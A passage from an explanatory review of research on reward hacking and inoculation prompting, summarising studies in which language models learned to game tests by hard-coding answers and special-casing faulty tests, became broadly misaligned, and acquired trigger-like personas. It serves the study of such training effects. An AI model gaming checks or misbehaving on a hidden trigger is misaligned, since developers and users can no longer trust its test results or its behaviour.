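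Other teams have had less success. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. When the models learned about the tricks only from the prompt, the overall misalignment rate was 4.0–6.4% in the most misaligned runs. It reached 14.8% in one run where the model had also trained on invented documents about the tricks. The prompt that asked for hacking produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's result, but Golechha and colleagues say the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this.

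Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on a more varied set of tasks. One of them often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, yet both scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, about the same as before training. The researchers then tested prohibition instead of permission, telling a model that hacking would be "terrible and evil" while still rewarding it. Cheating dropped briefly and recovered, and no wider misbehaviour followed. However, the model had already learned to cheat before the researchers added the prohibition, and it never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning, so a prohibition from the start of training might have had a different effect.

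Permission can therefore make a large difference, but only where cheating would otherwise spread, and researchers can't yet reliably predict where that is.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Anthropic's method is a form of *inoculation prompting*, in which an instruction during training asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. The developer removes the instruction after training. Two papers had introduced inoculation prompting a month earlier, for models that learn by imitating examples.

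Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish the probability $p$. The training loss on a Spanish answer is

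$$-\log p, \qquad \text{with } p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ measures the model's preference for Spanish. Each update raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.01. The push towards capitals stays the same. This argument carries over to reinforcement learning only if the model already cheats when told that it may. Otherwise, training still has to teach it to cheat.

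In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate an assistant that games its evaluation in simple tasks, many of which didn't involve computers. The models went on to hack in new and more serious ways, and some became more broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues also used this data, and found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to it greatly reduced this broader misalignment.

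Training data that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made models misaligned, though such tastes are not malicious. The same instruction worked in this case. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model treats such answers as signs of a malicious character, and that the instruction gives it another explanation for them.

*School of Reward Hacks* did not find wider misalignment in every model it trained, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows why a test of a model's answers might miss an internal change. A version of GPT-4o trained on reward hacks gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in a version trained without hacks.

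### Inoculating against a shortcut

Most of these studies measure misconduct, whereas the classroom experiments measured understanding. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the classroom experiments because two of its four settings involve shortcuts.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by imitating only programs that hard-coded the answer to the single test they were shown. When the training prompts requested code that worked only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than after the same training without that request. With two of the four wordings of the request, it also solved more problems than before training.

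In the other, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Stating the pattern in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost. Stating a false pattern about food or shoe size helped much less. This is good evidence that framing can affect whether a model learns a shortcut, though the model learned from examples, not from a reward.

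The developer has to know the shortcut in advance, and anyone who knows it can often add practice problems where the shortcut fails. An instruction is therefore more useful when better problems or checks are too expensive.

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also have a large effect. In a third setting, the answers that users proposed to maths problems during training were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

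Instructions that made a model misbehave more before training tended to inoculate it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. This supports the idea that inoculation works by making the behaviour unsurprising. But in a fifth case, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in training.

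### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

If permission stops a model from learning a bad habit, the model might learn the habit when the permission is removed, even if every training answer is honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave the model programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and prompted it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the incorrect ones. The model wrote special cases 28% of the time.

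The researchers discarded these cheats and kept 146 honest solutions, checking many by hand. They then removed the prompt and trained the model to imitate these solutions, including the reasoning that led to them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before. When they trained it on honest solutions with the prompt left in, it cheated less.

The reasoning probably explains much of the difference. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one solution, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function. A perfect check of the final program would accept this solution, and a process reward that penalized only false statements probably would too, since the reasoning contains none.

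Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions with the prompt removed increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot before training. All three still cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in.

The experiment used one round of imitation and deliberately created a mismatch between the prompt and the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today. They didn't train a model on the final programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning.

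Turner thinks the result supports the view that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become a goal for the model. A commenter objected that training favours whatever change most easily makes the rewarded text more likely, and that this change may not involve the computation that first produced the text. On either view, labelling answers correctly doesn't fully determine what the model learns.

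### When permission becomes a trigger

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when it sees text similar to the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found this repeatedly. In one case, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 innocuous answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the training format.

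When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the model almost never answered as Hitler in nine of ten runs if tested without that instruction. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, made the model answer as Hitler in many cases. The results varied widely between runs, and with a differently worded inoculation instruction in training, only prompts very close to it triggered the persona.

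The problem was smaller when training resembled reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions with an instruction to do so, then asked them unrelated questions. The table shows how often their answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned when the instruction was present.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
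|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, with reasoning | 3.1% |

In RLVR, a model learns from its own solutions, which usually include reasoning. This may be why Anthropic's results were better. But Anthropic also tested its models without the training instruction, so those tests could not show whether the instruction had become a trigger.

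Later studies give mixed evidence. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 under harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues had also reported a low rate for that model.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe training data. Telling the model it was *not* in the situation the word described still often triggered misbehaviour, so the model seemed to respond more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

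*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much clearer separation in reinforcement learning. Two models cheated nearly every time when the prompt included an extra line, and almost never when it didn't.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that a fixed but arbitrary prompt can also confine a habit to the training context. Some of the benefit of inoculation may therefore not depend on what the instruction means. But meaning still matters, because when Tan and colleagues replaced an instruction about writing faulty code with a similar one that didn't mention faults, the replacement didn't prevent misalignment.

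Despite these problems, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also reports that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Autonomy or association

Pupils and models can learn different things from the same reward when it is framed differently. For pupils, the usual explanation involves *autonomy*, the sense of acting by choice, and *attribution*, the reason pupils give themselves for what they do.

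For models, framing may instead change what they learn to associate with the rewarded behaviour, which doesn't require them to care about autonomy. A model rewarded for cheating without permission may come to associate cheating with a general trait, such as bad character, because its pretraining text links the two. If the instructions allow the cheating, the model may associate it with helpfulness or just with the words of the instruction.

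The explanations share the idea that when something outside a learner accounts for its behaviour, less of that behaviour is attributed to the learner itself. A pupil paid to read may conclude that the money was the reason and lose a motive the teacher wanted to encourage, while a model told to cheat may avoid acquiring a trait its developer wanted to prevent. But these similar results don't show that pupils and models share a mechanism, because the pupil has to draw a conclusion, whereas in the Spanish example the smaller update follows from the arithmetic.

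Several observations could help tell the explanations apart:

| Change | Expected if the model responds as pupils do | Expected if training ties behaviour to a trait or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Convince the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable | Less misbehaviour spreads | Little benefit if the old link to bad character remains |
| Reverse the meaning of the instruction but keep its words | The effect reverses | The words may still trigger the behaviour |
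| Replace the instruction with a name linked to the behaviour | Little effect, since a name gives no reason or choice | The name works like the instruction |
| Describe an ordinary reward in controlling or informative words | Controlling words reduce understanding | No difference unless the words evoke a relevant trait |

Jose and Stastny tried the first of these changes. They trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favorably, even when another model argued against it, and approved of its own cheating. But it still became misaligned after reinforcement learning in which the prompt gave no permission to hack. The four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated but had not been trained on the documents.

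If the model's stated view of hacking affected its learning the way a pupil's view of a grade does, the documents should have helped. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the model already strongly associated hacking with bad behaviour. Other documents, which linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did change what the model learned. After learning to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions, whereas reinforcement learning without the documents had no such effect. This fits the idea that training spreads along existing associations, and that adding an association is easier than removing one. The evidence is not decisive, because the experiment used one model, and the documents may have changed what it said about hacking without changing what it believed.

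The results for instructions with the opposite meaning also favour association, as does an experiment with names. Tan and colleagues taught a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as a direct instruction did, though the name gave it neither permission nor a reason to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

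These experiments therefore support only part of the motivational comparison. What a model reads about a reward can change what it learns, but there is little evidence that this happens because the model feels controlled or loses interest.

None of the experiments tried the last change in the table, which is the closest to Grolnick and Ryan's. To test it, a developer could train copies of a model on the same solvable problems with the same outcome reward. In the prompts, the developer would warn some copies that they will be graded and must do well, and tell others that the score shows which methods work. The developer would then test every copy with a neutral prompt on problems with the same structure but different incidental features. If the warned copies used more shortcuts, the developer would still need to repeat the training with arbitrary prompts that differed from the neutral prompt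 as much as the warnings did, to rule out an effect of the wording alone.
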